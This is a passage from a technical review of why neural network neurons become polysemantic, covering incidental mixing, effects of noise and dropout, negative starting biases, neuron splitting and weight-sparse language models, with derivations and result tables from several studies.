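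Some of the other 84% may not be mixed in the toy model's sense, because a neuron also fails the test if it mainly reads the ten coordinates that are irrelevant to the answer. But that probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 0.15 neurons and more than 3,000. The collision formula assumes that each feature concentrates on a single neuron, which happens in the toy model because of the L1 penalty and the one-feature inputs. This network has to fit a curved function for each cluster, which is harder than copying its input and takes several neurons per cluster, so features can be expected to occupy many neurons.

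The activation function also made a large difference. ReGLU passes one weighted sum of the inputs through a ReLU and multiplies the result by a second weighted sum. With ReGLU, only about 400 neurons were active. Of these, 44% were specialized, and 96% of the specialized ones fired mainly on their own cluster. All four networks that Abedsoltan and colleagues compared had 4,096 neurons, so the difference can't be due to width.

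The ReLU network had about 400 neurons that were both specialized and active mainly on one cluster, an average of 16 per cluster. If they are spread roughly evenly, every cluster has several of them, even though nine out of ten active neurons don't meet both criteria.

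## Does incidental mixing survive changes to the model and the data?

The toy network in which Lecomte and colleagues found incidental mixing makes it unusually easy for two features to share a neuron. No input contains two features at once, an L1 penalty drives each feature onto a single neuron, and the hidden layer has no activation function. Few real networks meet all of these conditions.

### When features occur together

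Two features that share a neuron with opposite signs, called an antipodal pair, cancel when both are present. When the data contain inputs with both features, sharing a neuron gives a higher loss than keeping them in separate neurons.

The commenter who raised this objection predicted that mixing would fall greatly if each feature appeared independently with a probability that was not too small, and would probably fall to zero if the probabilities were high enough and training lasted long enough. Lecomte and colleagues replied that most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, so they still expected each feature to end up on the neuron that had a head start. They agreed that the question needed a test, but the experiment in their post varied only the number of neurons.

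The toy model's equations give a rough estimate of what happens when two features can occur together. Let c be the probability that one feature is present when the other is. Inputs that contain both push the smaller of the two weights down until its square settles at about 1 − c/2. This leaves its feature slightly too weak, so feature benefit acts on it again, and any other entry of that feature's direction larger than about λ/(2c) grows instead of shrinking.

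With c = 0.001 and λ = 0.00001, the value from the numerical simulation, the threshold is 0.005. Entries in a layer of 1,024 neurons start at around 0.03, so when the collision happens, the feature probably still has a large enough entry on another neuron and can move there. With λ = 0.01, the threshold is 5, which is larger than any weight, so the pair stays together even though putting the two features on separate neurons would give a lower loss. On this estimate, the commenter is right unless c is smaller than about λ, but the estimate ignores all the other features, and an experiment would be better evidence.

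Very frequent co-occurrence can have the opposite effect. If two features are nearly always present together, giving both to one neuron means one active neuron instead of two, which helps when training penalizes activity. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) derives this kind of mixing for sparse autoencoders and attributes it to a high probability that both features are present, not to a positive correlation between them. For example, two independent features that are each present on 90% of inputs occur together on 81% of inputs. This mixing isn't incidental, because it follows from the need to keep both the reconstruction error and the information in the code low.

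### Noise instead of an L1 penalty

Lecomte and colleagues acknowledge that L1 penalties are uncommon and are not the main reason why neuron axes are special in modern networks. In the workshop version, they name noise in the hidden layer as a second cause. Noise with negative excess kurtosis can concentrate a feature on few neurons without any penalty.

Suppose that each neuron k receives independent noise ξₖ with mean 0, variance σ² and excess kurtosis κ. Reading a feature with direction w then adds an error w·ξ. The variance of this error is σ²‖w‖², however the feature is spread over the neurons. The fourth moment does depend on the spread. When we expand (w·ξ)⁴ and take the average, only the terms in which every ξₖ appears an even number of times remain:

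E[(w·ξ)⁴] = σ⁴(3‖w‖⁴ + κ Σₖ wₖ⁴)

For a direction of length 1, the sum Σₖ wₖ⁴ is 1 if the feature sits on one neuron and 1/r if it is spread equally over r neurons. If κ is negative, concentrating the feature therefore lowers the fourth moment, which means fewer very large errors. If κ is positive, spreading the feature lowers it. Gaussian noise has κ = 0, so the arrangement doesn't affect the fourth moment.

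Two-valued noise, which is +σ or −σ with equal probability, has κ = −2, the lowest possible value. If a feature sits on one neuron, the error is always σ or −σ. If it is spread equally over two neurons, the error is zero half the time and ±1.41σ otherwise. The variance is σ² in both cases, but the fourth moment is σ⁴ with one neuron and 2σ⁴ with two.

A squared loss on a linear output would not distinguish these cases, since it depends only on the variance. The output ReLU makes the difference. When a feature is absent, its output stays at zero until the noise exceeds some threshold, which a negative bias or a negative dot product with the present feature can supply. The expected squared error of that output is:

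| Threshold | Feature on one neuron | Feature on two neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50σ² | 0.50σ² |
| 0.5σ | 0.13σ² | 0.21σ² |
| σ | 0 | 0.04σ² |

With any threshold between 0 and 1.41σ, the concentrated feature has the lower loss. Once noise has concentrated every feature, features can collide on a neuron just as they do under the L1 penalty. Lecomte and colleagues' mechanism for incidental mixing therefore doesn't depend on an unusual training loss, but it does depend on the shape of the noise, and it has little effect if the noise in a real network is close to Gaussian.

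### When the hidden layer has a ReLU

With a ReLU in the hidden layer, a neuron could no longer go to −1 for one of its two features, so it would respond only to the other. Two features could share a neuron only if both had positive weights, and training breaks up those collisions. The pairs predicted by the collision count should therefore disappear.

More elaborate arrangements can still produce mixed neurons. Here is one with three features and three neurons, where a = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71:

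- W₁ = (a, a, −a)
- W₂ = (a, −a, a)
- W₃ = (−a, a, a)

If feature 1 is present alone, the activations after the ReLU are (0.71, 0.71, 0). Projecting them onto W₁ gives 1, and projecting them onto W₂ and W₃ gives 0, so the reconstruction is perfect even though every neuron responds to two of the three features. The reconstruction is also perfect when two features are present. For example, features 1 and 2 together give the activations (1.41, 0, 0), from which the output ReLU recovers 1, 1 and 0. The reconstruction fails only when all three features are present, giving ½ for each.

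Neuron 1 is ambiguous on its own, but the other two neurons show which feature made it active. Lecomte and colleagues had expected something like this, noting that mixing can also be harmless when the context shows which of two features is present.

An L1 penalty on activations would remove this mixed arrangement, because one feature at strength 1 produces activations that add up to 1.41, compared with 1 if the feature has its own neuron. Without the penalty, the clean and mixed arrangements are equally good on inputs with one or two features. The penalty therefore makes a ReLU layer cleaner, although in the linear layer it causes pairs of features to share a neuron.

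One commenter wrote that a more principled demonstration of mixing would use an activation function on the hidden layer and more neurons than features. Jermyn and colleagues had trained such networks a year earlier.

### Equal loss, different neurons

In the main task, the feature decoder, the network recovers 512 features from a random projection of them onto 64 numbers. Each feature is present with probability 1/64 and, when present, has a random strength between 0 and 1. An input contains about eight features on average, so features occur together. The network has a hidden layer with biases and a ReLU, followed by a linear output layer. The main experiments used 1,024 neurons, two per feature, and no L1 penalty.

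Jermyn and colleagues trained this network with several learning rates (the size of each training step). The final losses were nearly the same, but the networks ranged from mostly polysemantic to mostly monosemantic, with higher learning rates producing more clean neurons. The polysemantic networks could therefore have avoided mixing without noticeably raising the loss. Jermyn and colleagues weakly favour the view that these networks sit in separate minima, because if a path of equal loss connected them, they would expect the number of clean neurons to keep changing after the loss levelled off.

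Unlike the pairs that Lecomte and colleagues describe, most of the mixed neurons responded to most of the 512 features. In the most polysemantic networks, Jermyn and colleagues couldn't work out what these neurons were computing. The result confirms that neurons can stay mixed when there are enough of them for every feature, even with a ReLU and co-occurring features, but it doesn't confirm the collision mechanism or its n²/(4m) prediction.

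The clean neurons had moderately negative biases, and the mixed ones had small positive biases. As in the toy autoencoder, a negative bias filters out weak interference from other features. Jermyn and colleagues turned this observation into a method:

1. Shift all the starting biases by −1. The typical input to a neuron at the start is only about √(1/64) = 0.125, so no neuron is active.
2. Let the biases decay slowly toward zero. Inactive neurons receive no gradient and can't learn, so without this step training would never begin.
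3. Switch the decay off for the second half of training, so that the final network is a minimum of the ordinary loss.

With this initialization, every learning rate gave a highly monosemantic network with a comparable loss. Between 30% and 50% of the neurons were monosemantic, or 0.6 to 1 monosemantic neuron per feature. The starting bias hardly mattered as long as it was below about −0.125 for this feature frequency. At biases closer to zero, the number of monosemantic neurons dropped quickly. The method also worked when feature frequencies followed a power law, as word frequencies do. With GeLU, it worked best at a starting bias close to −1 and required small starting weights.

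The best network trained with an L1 penalty on its activations was about as monosemantic as the one with negative starting biases, but had a somewhat higher loss. Too strong a penalty hurt the reconstruction, and too weak a one left more neurons mixed.

Even the cleanest networks kept a group of highly polysemantic neurons. With the negative start, 65 neurons had positive biases, one more than the 64 input numbers. There were 33 with 32 input numbers and 130 with 128. Together these neurons compute a roughly linear function that adjusts the network's confidence in its output. Neither a shortage of neurons nor chance seems to explain them, because their number grows with the size of the input rather than the number of neurons per feature, and they are useful to the network.

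Jermyn and colleagues also tested two other tasks. The findings were similar when the network had to output a second random projection of the features. When it had to output the absolute value of the difference between two sets of features, the cleaner networks had a lower loss, but training often ended in a mixed network anyway. A negative starting bias was no longer enough to prevent this, and the researchers needed either a high learning rate or a slower decay of the biases.

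### Adding neurons to the feature decoder

Jermyn and colleagues also varied the width from 16 neurons to well above 512, the number of features, with starting biases around zero or −1. As the width grew, the loss fell until the layer had more neurons than features and then hardly changed, while the number of monosemantic neurons kept rising.

How the two starts compared depended on the width:

| Neurons | Loss with negative starting biases, compared with biases around zero |
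|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | no visible difference |
| 256, 384 and 512 | slightly higher |
| more than 512 | lower |

Below 512 neurons, mixing is slightly useful, as the capacity argument predicts. Jermyn and colleagues cautiously conclude that mixing compensates for having too few neurons. But in their data, the starting biases also affect mixing when width is ample. Above 512 neurons, where mixing is slightly harmful, networks whose biases start around zero still have many more mixed neurons than those whose biases start at −1.

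Jermyn and colleagues tried to offset the extra computation from the added neurons by leaving out connections at random, but even a modest reduction in connections raised the loss substantially. For the same amount of computation, a narrower dense network did better than a wider sparse one.

Finally, they varied how often features appear, which is the closest they came to testing the objection about co-occurrence. The number of monosemantic neurons was highest when each feature was present in about one input in 32, or 16 features per input. It fell gradually as features became more frequent, and almost none were left when an input contained about 128 features, twice as many as there were input numbers.

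This result appears to contradict the commenter's prediction, but it comes from compressing the inputs. With 64 input numbers, the network can recover the features exactly only if few are present at once. When too many are present, it uses a different algorithm that only approximates them. This limit doesn't apply to the network of Lecomte and colleagues, where each feature has its own input coordinate. A direct test would keep their uncompressed inputs and change only how often features occur together, by raising that rate.

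### Mixing that protects against lost neurons

Mixing features can also be useful in a network with plenty of neurons. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, compare a layer to a message sent over a noisy channel. Error-correcting codes add redundancy to a message so that the receiver can recover it if part is lost. A layer can add similar redundancy by spreading each feature over several neurons.

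The source of noise that they consider is dropout, which switches off a random fraction D of the neurons at each training step. Two features and three neurons are enough to see why mixed neurons are useful here. Let the neurons carry x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂. If any one of them is lost, the other two still determine both features. For example, x₁ is the third activation minus the second. If each neuron fails with probability 10%, the chance of recovering both features is:

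| Arrangement | Neurons | Chance of recovering both features |
|---|---|---|
| One clean neuron per feature | 2 | 81% |
| Two clean neurons and one mixed neuron | 3 | 97% |
| Two clean neurons per feature | 4 | 98% |

Clean copies also protect the features, but they take four neurons, while using a mixed neuron gives nearly the same protection with three.

The advantage of error correction grows with the number of layers. If a layer could carry an amount of information C without noise, Marshall and Kirchner estimate that a code without redundancy keeps about C(1 − D)ᴺ after N layers with dropout rate D. With error correction, the network can carry C(1 − D) through all N layers. For D = 0.1 and ten layers, this is 35% of C without redundancy and 90% with error correction.

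Dropout and two-valued noise act on the same quantity in opposite directions. Suppose that a feature with a direction w of length 1 is present in the toy autoencoder, and that dropout scales up the remaining neurons to compensate for the missing ones. The variance of the feature's reading is then

D/(1 − D) · Σₖ wₖ⁴

For D = 0.1, this is 0.11 if the feature sits on one neuron and 0.011 if it is spread equally over ten. Dropout therefore favours spreading, while noise with negative excess kurtosis favours concentration. If a layer has four neurons per feature and spreads each feature over ten neurons, the average neuron carries 2.5 features. With ten neurons per feature, each feature could have ten neurons of its own, so a wider layer could combine protection against dropout with neurons that each carry only one feature, though training may not produce this arrangement.

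Marshall and Kirchner tested for redundancy by measuring how the variance of a layer's activations is spread across directions. In a redundant code, a few directions account for most of the variance. In an autoencoder trained on images, more dropout generally concentrated the variance in fewer directions, and random projections of the activations explained more of the input's variance. They also found that information about the input did not decay exponentially through the layers of an autoencoder trained with dropout.

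This is reasonable evidence that dropout makes layers more redundant, but only indirect evidence about whether their neurons are mixed. A layer with several clean copies of each feature would also concentrate its variance in few directions. The language model that Marshall and Kirchner examined showed a slow decline in variance at every depth, which on their account means little redundancy. They didn't vary the width, so their results don't show whether a wider layer would use its extra neurons for clean copies or mixed ones. *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025) builds on their account to detect unfamiliar inputs to specialized language models, but it cites the link between redundancy and mixing as background.

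Several neurons for one feature aren't necessarily redundant. Jermyn and colleagues found that a few features in the feature decoder had two monosemantic neurons each. Together, the two neurons sorted apparent features into those that were probably real and those that were probably interference.

If mixing protects the network, removing it would make the network worse, and the mixing should appear in every training run. In the toy model of Lecomte and colleagues, mixing is an accident of training, because chance determines which features share a neuron and sharing doesn't affect the loss.

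### Possible remedies

If chance decides which features share a neuron, changing how training starts might reduce mixing. Negative starting biases are the best-supported remedy. Jermyn and colleagues showed that they work for three tasks, two activation functions and two distributions of feature frequency. However, all of these tests used small networks with one hidden layer and artificial features, and even then the absolute-value task needed extra tuning.

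Orthogonal initialization is a less promising option. It starts the features at right angles, so they don't interfere at first, but two of them can still have their largest entries on the same neuron, which is all a collision requires. Collisions become slightly rarer because a large entry of one feature leaves a little less room for the other on that neuron. For 256 features and 256 neurons, a rough calculation suggests that the number of mixed neurons falls by only about a seventh, from 64 to around 55. At 4,096 neurons the reduction is about 2%. Early interference was never the main problem in the toy model, so removing it shouldn't change much.

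Lecomte and colleagues propose duplicating a mixed neuron. In their toy model, this would separate its two features only about half of the time, but the odds would improve if the features sometimes occurred together. After the duplication, the two features point in opposite directions in the plane of the two copies. When both are present, their squared error is 2cos²φ, where φ is the angle between them. This error is 2 at 180° and falls to zero at 90°, so a small disturbance is enough to start separating the features, as long as the L1 penalty is weak.

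Kong and colleagues' splitting method also turns one neuron into several, but each new neuron starts with different inputs, so the method doesn't rely on noise to make them different.

### Telling an accident from a shortage

The three explanations for a mixed neuron predict different outcomes when a researcher retrains or changes the network:

| Experiment | Too few neurons | Accident of initialization | Protection against noise |
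|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain from other starting weights | The less important features share again | Different features share | Features are spread out again |
| Add neurons, keep the features fixed | Sharing ends at about one neuron per feature | Sharing falls in proportion to 1/m | Sharing may continue |
| Move one feature of a mixed neuron to a new neuron | Loss falls | Loss stays the same, or falls slightly if the features co-occur | Loss may rise under noise |

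Measuring the total amount of mixing isn't enough for the first experiment, because chance collisions and a shortage of neurons both predict a number of mixed neurons that barely changes between runs of a large network. One has to check which features share a neuron, and whether they are the same ones in each run. The second experiment requires knowing that the wider network represents the same features as the narrow one, which is hard to establish for photographs or text.

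In their September 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues describe incidental mixing as a mechanism established in stylized settings, and conclude that polysemantic responses alone don't show what caused the mixing. To show that a layer of m neurons has more than m features, one would have to recover more than m features from its activations. They point out that labeling the neurons doesn't establish how many features there are or what directions they take.

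A test also has to rule out other kinds of mixing. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives three ways for neurons to be mixed without superposition. Features may lie at right angles to each other but not along the neuron axes, as in the rotated two-neuron example. The network may represent features nonlinearly, so that a feature isn't a direction. Or the representation may be compositional and have no separate features. Only the first fits the toy models, and a researcher who looked only for collisions would miss all three.

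In language models, a neuron can also look like a collision when it responds to one word in two senses. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* observes that earlier studies, including the one by Lecomte and colleagues and a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues of how polysemanticity emerges during training, did not check whether the inputs that activate a neuron share a word. If they do, neither a shortage of neurons nor chance is needed to explain the response.

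Jermyn and colleagues' comparison needs less information than any of the experiments in the table. If two networks have the same width and the same loss but one has cleaner neurons, the extra mixing in the other was avoidable. This works without a list of features, provided the measure of mixing is reliable. The comparison can't show that mixing was unavoidable, because failing to find a cleaner network doesn't prove that none exists. Lecomte and colleagues ended the workshop paper by calling for measurements of the trade-off between performance and polysemanticity in trained networks, to find out how much of the mixing is avoidable.

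## Does adding neurons without adding weights separate features?

Widening a network normally adds weights as well as neurons, so either addition could explain a wider network's higher accuracy or less mixed neurons. To separate the two effects, researchers have widened networks while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed.

### Wider image classifiers with the same number of weights

The first careful experiments of this kind concerned accuracy. Golubeva, Neyshabur and Gur-Ari (2020), in *Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?*, tried several ways to widen a network at a fixed number of weights. Narrow bottlenecks between the wide layers either lowered accuracy from the outset or gave almost no gain from width. The most successful method picked weights at random before training and held them at zero throughout. For ResNet-18, an image classifier, on ImageNet, the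 results were:

| Neurons in the first layer | Dense network: accuracy (weights) | Sparse network with 11.7 million weights: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 68.0% (11.7 million) | – |
| 90 | 69.1% (22.8 million) | 69.6% |
| 128 | 70.2% (45.7 million) | 70.0% |
| 181 | 70.9% (90.7 million) | 70.7% |
| 256 | 71.9% (180.6 million) | 70.5% |

Up to a width of 181, the sparse networks did about as well as dense networks with up to eight times as many weights. At greater widths, so few connections remained that the networks trained less well.

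Golubeva and colleagues didn't look at individual neurons, so their result doesn't show that the wider networks were less mixed. One of their experiments suggests that reduced mixing isn't the whole explanation for the accuracy gain. Adding neurons without adding weights also raised accuracy in a digit classifier with no activation function. The output of such a network depends only on the product of its weight matrices, so whether individual neurons are mixed doesn't affect the output.

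### Splitting a neuron into sub-neurons

Kong and colleagues applied the idea to mixed neurons. If features interfere because they share neurons, they reasoned, then spreading the same weights over more neurons should reduce the interference. They start from a dense network with one hidden layer and proceed as follows:

1. Train the network for 25 epochs (passes through the training data), which brings it to at least 95% of the accuracy it would eventually reach.
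2. Replace each neuron with α sub-neurons that have the same bias, and divide its inputs among them so that each input goes to exactly one sub-neuron.
3. Give every sub-neuron a copy of the original neuron's outgoing weights.
4. Remove the smallest weights until the total is back to the original number.
5. Train for another 25 epochs with the removed weights held at zero. The dense network they compare it with also trains for another 25 epochs.

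With 32 inputs, 8 neurons, 1 output and α = 2, the split keeps the number of incoming weights at 256, or 16 per sub-neuron, and doubles the outgoing weights from 8 to 16. Step 4 then removes only 8 weights. It removes a much larger share when there are many outputs. With 512 inputs, 8 neurons, 100 outputs and α = 4, the split raises the total from 4,896 to 7,296 weights, and step 4 removes about a third of them.

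### How neurons compute a logical formula

The main test is a task in which the features are known, a logical formula of the form

(x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃ AND x₄) OR (x₅ AND x₆ AND x₇ AND x₈) OR …

Each bracket is a clause, which counts as one feature, and no input appears in two clauses. The network must output whether at least one clause has all four of its inputs on. Inputs that are on have random values between 3 and 3.5, and inputs that are off have values between 0 and 0.5.

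One neuron can detect a clause if it has weights of 1 on the clause's four inputs and a bias of −11. If any input is off, the inputs sum to at most 3 × 3.5 + 0.5 = 11, and the neuron outputs zero. If all four are on, they sum to at least 12, and the neuron fires.

Trained networks often spread this computation over several neurons. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, call the set of neurons that computes a feature its code, and they call this scheme feature-channel coding. In one example, a network computes x₃ AND x₆ on neurons 4 and 10, which each calculate ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1) for inputs of 0 or 1. Different codes can share neurons, which makes those neurons polysemantic. Suppose x₂ AND x₄ uses neurons 4 and 7, so neuron 4 now adds all four inputs. If only x₂ and x₃ are on, neuron 4 fires although neither AND is true. Neurons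 7 and 10 stay at zero, so a later layer that reads whole codes receives only half of the usual signal for each feature and can filter it out.

In small networks trained on logical formulas, Adler and colleagues found such codes much more often than expected by chance. With longer formulas, the networks ran out of room for codes that overlap only slightly, and accuracy broke down. Extra neurons reduce the overlap. If each code occupies 4 neurons chosen at random, two codes share an average of 2 neurons in a layer of 8, but only 0.5 in a layer of 32.

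### The collision estimate

Kong and colleagues estimate how much splitting reduces the sharing of neurons. They count a collision whenever one neuron reads all the inputs of two different clauses. (These are not the collisions of Lecomte and colleagues, where two features settle on one neuron during training.) A dense neuron reads every input, so with m neurons and n clauses there are

m · n(n − 1)/2

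collisions, which is 8 × 28 = 224 for 8 neurons and 8 clauses.

After the split, a sub-neuron reads a fraction 1/α of the inputs. If each clause has k inputs, two clauses have 2k, and the chance that a sub-neuron reads all of them is about α^(−2k). There are α times as many neurons, so the number of collisions changes by a factor of

α · α^(−2k) = α^(−(2k−1))

For k = 4 and α = 2, this is 1/128. The approximation assumes many inputs. With only 32, the exact factor is about 1/409.

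A network also needs some neurons that read whole clauses. A sub-neuron reads all k inputs of a given clause with probability of about α^(−k). From this, Kong and colleagues calculate that random splitting probably leaves every clause with such a sub-neuron if

m > α^(k−1) · ln(n/ε)

where ε is the acceptable risk of missing a clause. For 8 clauses, α = 2 and a risk of 5%, the dense network needs about 41 neurons before the split.

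### Results on the logical formula

In an illustration with 8 clauses and 8 neurons, Kong and colleagues split each neuron in two. One version divided the inputs at random. The other used the formula to keep all four inputs of each clause in the same sub-neuron. They trained for 1,000 epochs before the split and 1,000 after. The accuracies in the table below come from the experiment, and the other rows follow from how each network assigns its inputs.

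| | Dense | Random split | Clause-aware split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Expected collisions | 224 | 0.5 | 96 |
| Chance that some neuron reads a given clause in full | 100% | 57% | 100% |
| Test accuracy | 78.7% | 88.7% | 99.4% |

Both splits helped, but the number of collisions doesn't explain their ranking. The clause-aware split has far more collisions than the random one, because each of its sub-neurons reads four whole clauses, yet its accuracy is more than ten points higher. The random split does worse, probably because it breaks up clauses. The neuron in the earlier example has a bias of −11. If the split gives two of its inputs to each sub-neuron, neither sum exceeds 7, so neither sub-neuron fires until further training corrects this.

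The collision count also leaves out partial mixing. A random sub-neuron receives 16 of the 32 inputs, or about two per clause, and has a 95% chance of receiving at least one input from any given clause. It will rarely have a collision, but it could still respond to parts of nearly every clause.

A shortage of neurons doesn't explain the dense network's low accuracy either. Eight neurons with the weights described above, one for each clause, solve this task perfectly, but training didn't find that solution. Kong and colleagues describe collisions as a proxy for how hard the training problem is, because a neuron that reads several clauses receives conflicting updates. That explanation fits this example better than a shortage of neurons does. Splitting seems to have removed avoidable mixing here, the kind that Jermyn and colleagues removed by changing the starting biases.

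Kong and colleagues varied the number of neurons and clauses, using the ordinary schedule of 25 epochs before and after the split. With 8 clauses, the relative gain from splitting shrank as the dense network got wider. With 8 neurons, the gain grew with the number of clauses up to about 16 and then levelled off.

They also placed a trainable layer in front of the classifier, so that the neurons no longer received the formula's inputs directly. Random splitting still helped, raising accuracy from 91.6% to 94.4% with 8 clauses and 32 neurons, even though the dense network had four neurons per clause.

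### Capacity and cosine similarity

To measure the overlap between features directly, Kong and colleagues calculated each clause's capacity, the fraction of a dimension it has to itself, and added up the capacities. All the networks started with 8 neurons. A dense network's total capacity can't exceed 8 or the number of clauses, whichever is smaller.

| Clauses | Maximum for the dense network | Dense | Random split | Clause-aware split |
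|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 8 | 3.9 | 6.8 | 7.0 |
| 20 | 8 | 5.8 | 12.0 | 13.1 |
| 32 | 8 | 7.7 | 13.8 | 16.9 |

With 3 or 8 clauses, the dense network had enough room to give every clause a full dimension but used only about half to two thirds of that room. Splitting recovered most of the rest. With 32 clauses, the dense network used nearly all of its eight dimensions, and the split networks reached totals above eight, the limit for any network of 8 neurons. The 32-clause results are the study's best evidence that extra neurons reduce crowding without extra weights. Even so, a total of 16.9 for 32 clauses gives each clause only about half a dimension on average.

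The other measure was the average cosine similarity between the neurons' weight vectors. In the network with 8 clauses, it fell from 0.29 to 0.17 with the random split and to 0.15 with the clause-aware one. This is weaker evidence, because splitting lowers the similarity even without further training. Two sub-neurons of the same original neuron receive different inputs, so their weight vectors are at right angles. Sub-neurons of different neurons share only some inputs, and by a rough calculation, random masks alone divide their similarity by α. The measured values were mostly between 40% and 60% of the dense ones, about what the masks alone would produce at α = 2.

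Across networks of different widths, larger gains in accuracy were associated with larger changes in both measures. Kong and colleagues also traced which weights contribute when a clause is true. The clause-aware networks generally had a smaller share of weights that contributed to two or more clauses. Since the experimenters gave these networks information about which inputs belong together, the structure doesn't come entirely from training.

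None of these measures identifies what a neuron responds to. This matters little for the logical formula, because its features are known. With photographs, though, neurons could remain just as hard to interpret even if their weight vectors overlap less.

### Results on images

The image experiments mainly measure accuracy. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the classifier received 512 numbers per photograph from CLIP, whose weights stayed fixed. Kong and colleagues compared the dense network with their split network and with a control. The control has the same number of sub-neurons and nonzero weights as the split network, but it chooses each sub-neuron's inputs independently, so sub-neurons can share inputs.

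| Neurons before splitting | Dense | Split without overlap | Split with overlapping inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7% | 50.9% | 51.0% |
| 8 | 57.8% | 65.8% | 64.8% |
| 16 | 69.7% | 72.8% | 71.8% |
| 32 | 76.4% | 77.1% | 76.0% |
| 64 | 78.6% | 78.8% | 78.1% |
| 128 | 79.2% | 79.4% | 79.1% |

The gain was large in very narrow networks and almost disappeared at 64 neurons. Other datasets showed the same pattern. On FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, random splitting raised accuracy from 63.5% to 79.8% with 3 neurons, but only from 85.2% to 86.1% with 10. On 100 ImageNet classes, the gain was 22 points with 3 neurons and 0.6 points with 16. On all 1,000 classes, with a five-layer classifier, accuracy rose by about one point at the narrowest widths and by 0.1 points with 16 neurons.

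The gain persisted when the task grew along with the network. Kong and colleagues trained classifiers on 40, 60, 80 or 100 of the CIFAR-100 classes. Random splitting added 0.8 points with 10 neurons and 40 classes, and 0.9 points with 25 neurons and 100 classes. With the number of classes fixed at 100, the gain fell from 5.9 points at 10 neurons to 0.9 at 25. This supports the idea that the ratio of features to neurons matters more than neuron count alone, although class count is only a rough stand-in for the number of features.

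Some of the largest improvements show that splitting can help a network start learning, which is different from separating features that the network already represents. When an image network and its classifier were trained together, the dense version with 4 neurons failed to learn. Its accuracy was 1.0%, no better than guessing among 100 classes. Splitting raised accuracy to between 3.7% and 30.9%, depending on the type of split and on how many numbers per image the classifier received.

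### What explains the gain?

For images, Kong and colleagues had no list of features to guide the split, so they grouped inputs whose weights were similar in the dense network and kept each group together. This split did about as well as a random one. They suspect that the grouping failed to find the true features. It is also possible that the inputs don't form separate groups by feature. The collision estimate assumes that each feature depends on a few inputs of its own, but in a CLIP representation, a feature such as "has fur" is probably spread over many of the 512 numbers. A sub-neuron that reads a quarter of them would then still receive part of almost every feature.

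The control with overlapping inputs tests whether adding neurons is enough. With 4 neurons, it did as well as the split without overlap. The 100 class scores are a linear function of the hidden activations, so with 4 neurons they can vary along only 4 directions, and adding neurons in any way allows more. At 8 and 16 neurons, the control still got most of the gain, but from 32 neurons on it did worse than the dense network. Kong and colleagues conclude that widening alone doesn't explain the gain, and that dividing the inputs without overlap reduces collisions.

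The first half of that conclusion holds for the wider networks, but the second half doesn't follow from their estimate. A collision depends on which inputs a single sub-neuron receives, and both random schemes select the same number of inputs at random, so the expected number of collisions is the same with and without overlap. The derivation assumes that each sub-neuron's inputs are drawn independently, which describes the control better than the method.

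The two schemes keep different numbers of trained weights. A split without overlap keeps every incoming weight until the pruning in step 4. When sub-neurons choose their inputs independently, some inputs are chosen by none of them. For α = 4, each input has a (3/4)⁴, or 32%, chance of being left out, so the control loses about a third of each neuron's trained incoming weights. That could explain its lower accuracy in wide networks, where the dense version is already good and has more accuracy to lose. A control retrained from scratch would help to decide between these explanations.

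### Language models with very few weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried a more extreme version in language models and looked at what the neurons respond to. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. With so few connections, a neuron can't easily combine many features, and a feature can't easily spread over many neurons.

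They measured interpretability by the size of circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, they removed as many neurons and other components as possible while keeping performance at a set level, then counted the remaining connections. At a comparable loss on the training data, circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in dense models.

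Gao and colleagues also widened the models while keeping the number of layers and nonzero weights fixed, which lowered the loss and made the circuits smaller. They point out that a wider model has fewer nonzero weights per neuron and more freedom in where to put them. Multiplying the number of possible positions by 16 adds about 4 bits of choice for every nonzero weight. This experiment is the closest language-model counterpart to those of Kong and colleagues, and the results agree. However, circuit size may exaggerate the benefit, because when each neuron has fewer connections, a circuit with the same number of neurons will tend to have fewer too.

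In the circuit for closing strings, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. A second is positive for double quotation marks and negative for single ones. An attention head, the component that moves information between positions in the text, then copies the type of mark to the end of the string. The circuit's neurons and attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues found that some components of the circuit have the same meaning throughout the training data and others don't.

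In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several components that also served other tasks, although much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be useful to the network, or that their layers, which have thousands of neurons, may need to be as wide as sparse autoencoders, which can have millions. They didn't test the second explanation.

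One replication casts doubt on inferring a neuron's meaning from a circuit. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and again found smaller circuits than in dense models for two of three tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits. Some components also changed their role when he removed the rest of the network. One responded to questions in the circuit but didn't distinguish questions from statements in the full model. The removal procedure also found a circuit of about 30 components for the nonsense task of predicting "is" after male names and "when" after female ones. Drori blames the procedure and leaves open whether sparse training itself makes models more interpretable.

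Evidence from single weights avoids this problem. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models. A weight between two polysemantic neurons connects many pairs of meanings at once, so individually explainable weights suggest that the neurons they connect have few meanings.

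### Few weights or few active neurons?

Gao and colleagues also limited activity in their models, allowing only a quarter of the neurons to be active at a time. Limiting activity can make neurons cleaner by itself, so some of the benefit may not come from the sparse weights. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, studied such a limit without restricting the weights. They trained small five-layer language models on children's stories and tested 100 neurons from each of four models. For each neuron, another language model wrote a description based on the texts that activate it most, then used only that description to judge which of 20 new texts would activate it. Guessing gives a score of 0.5.

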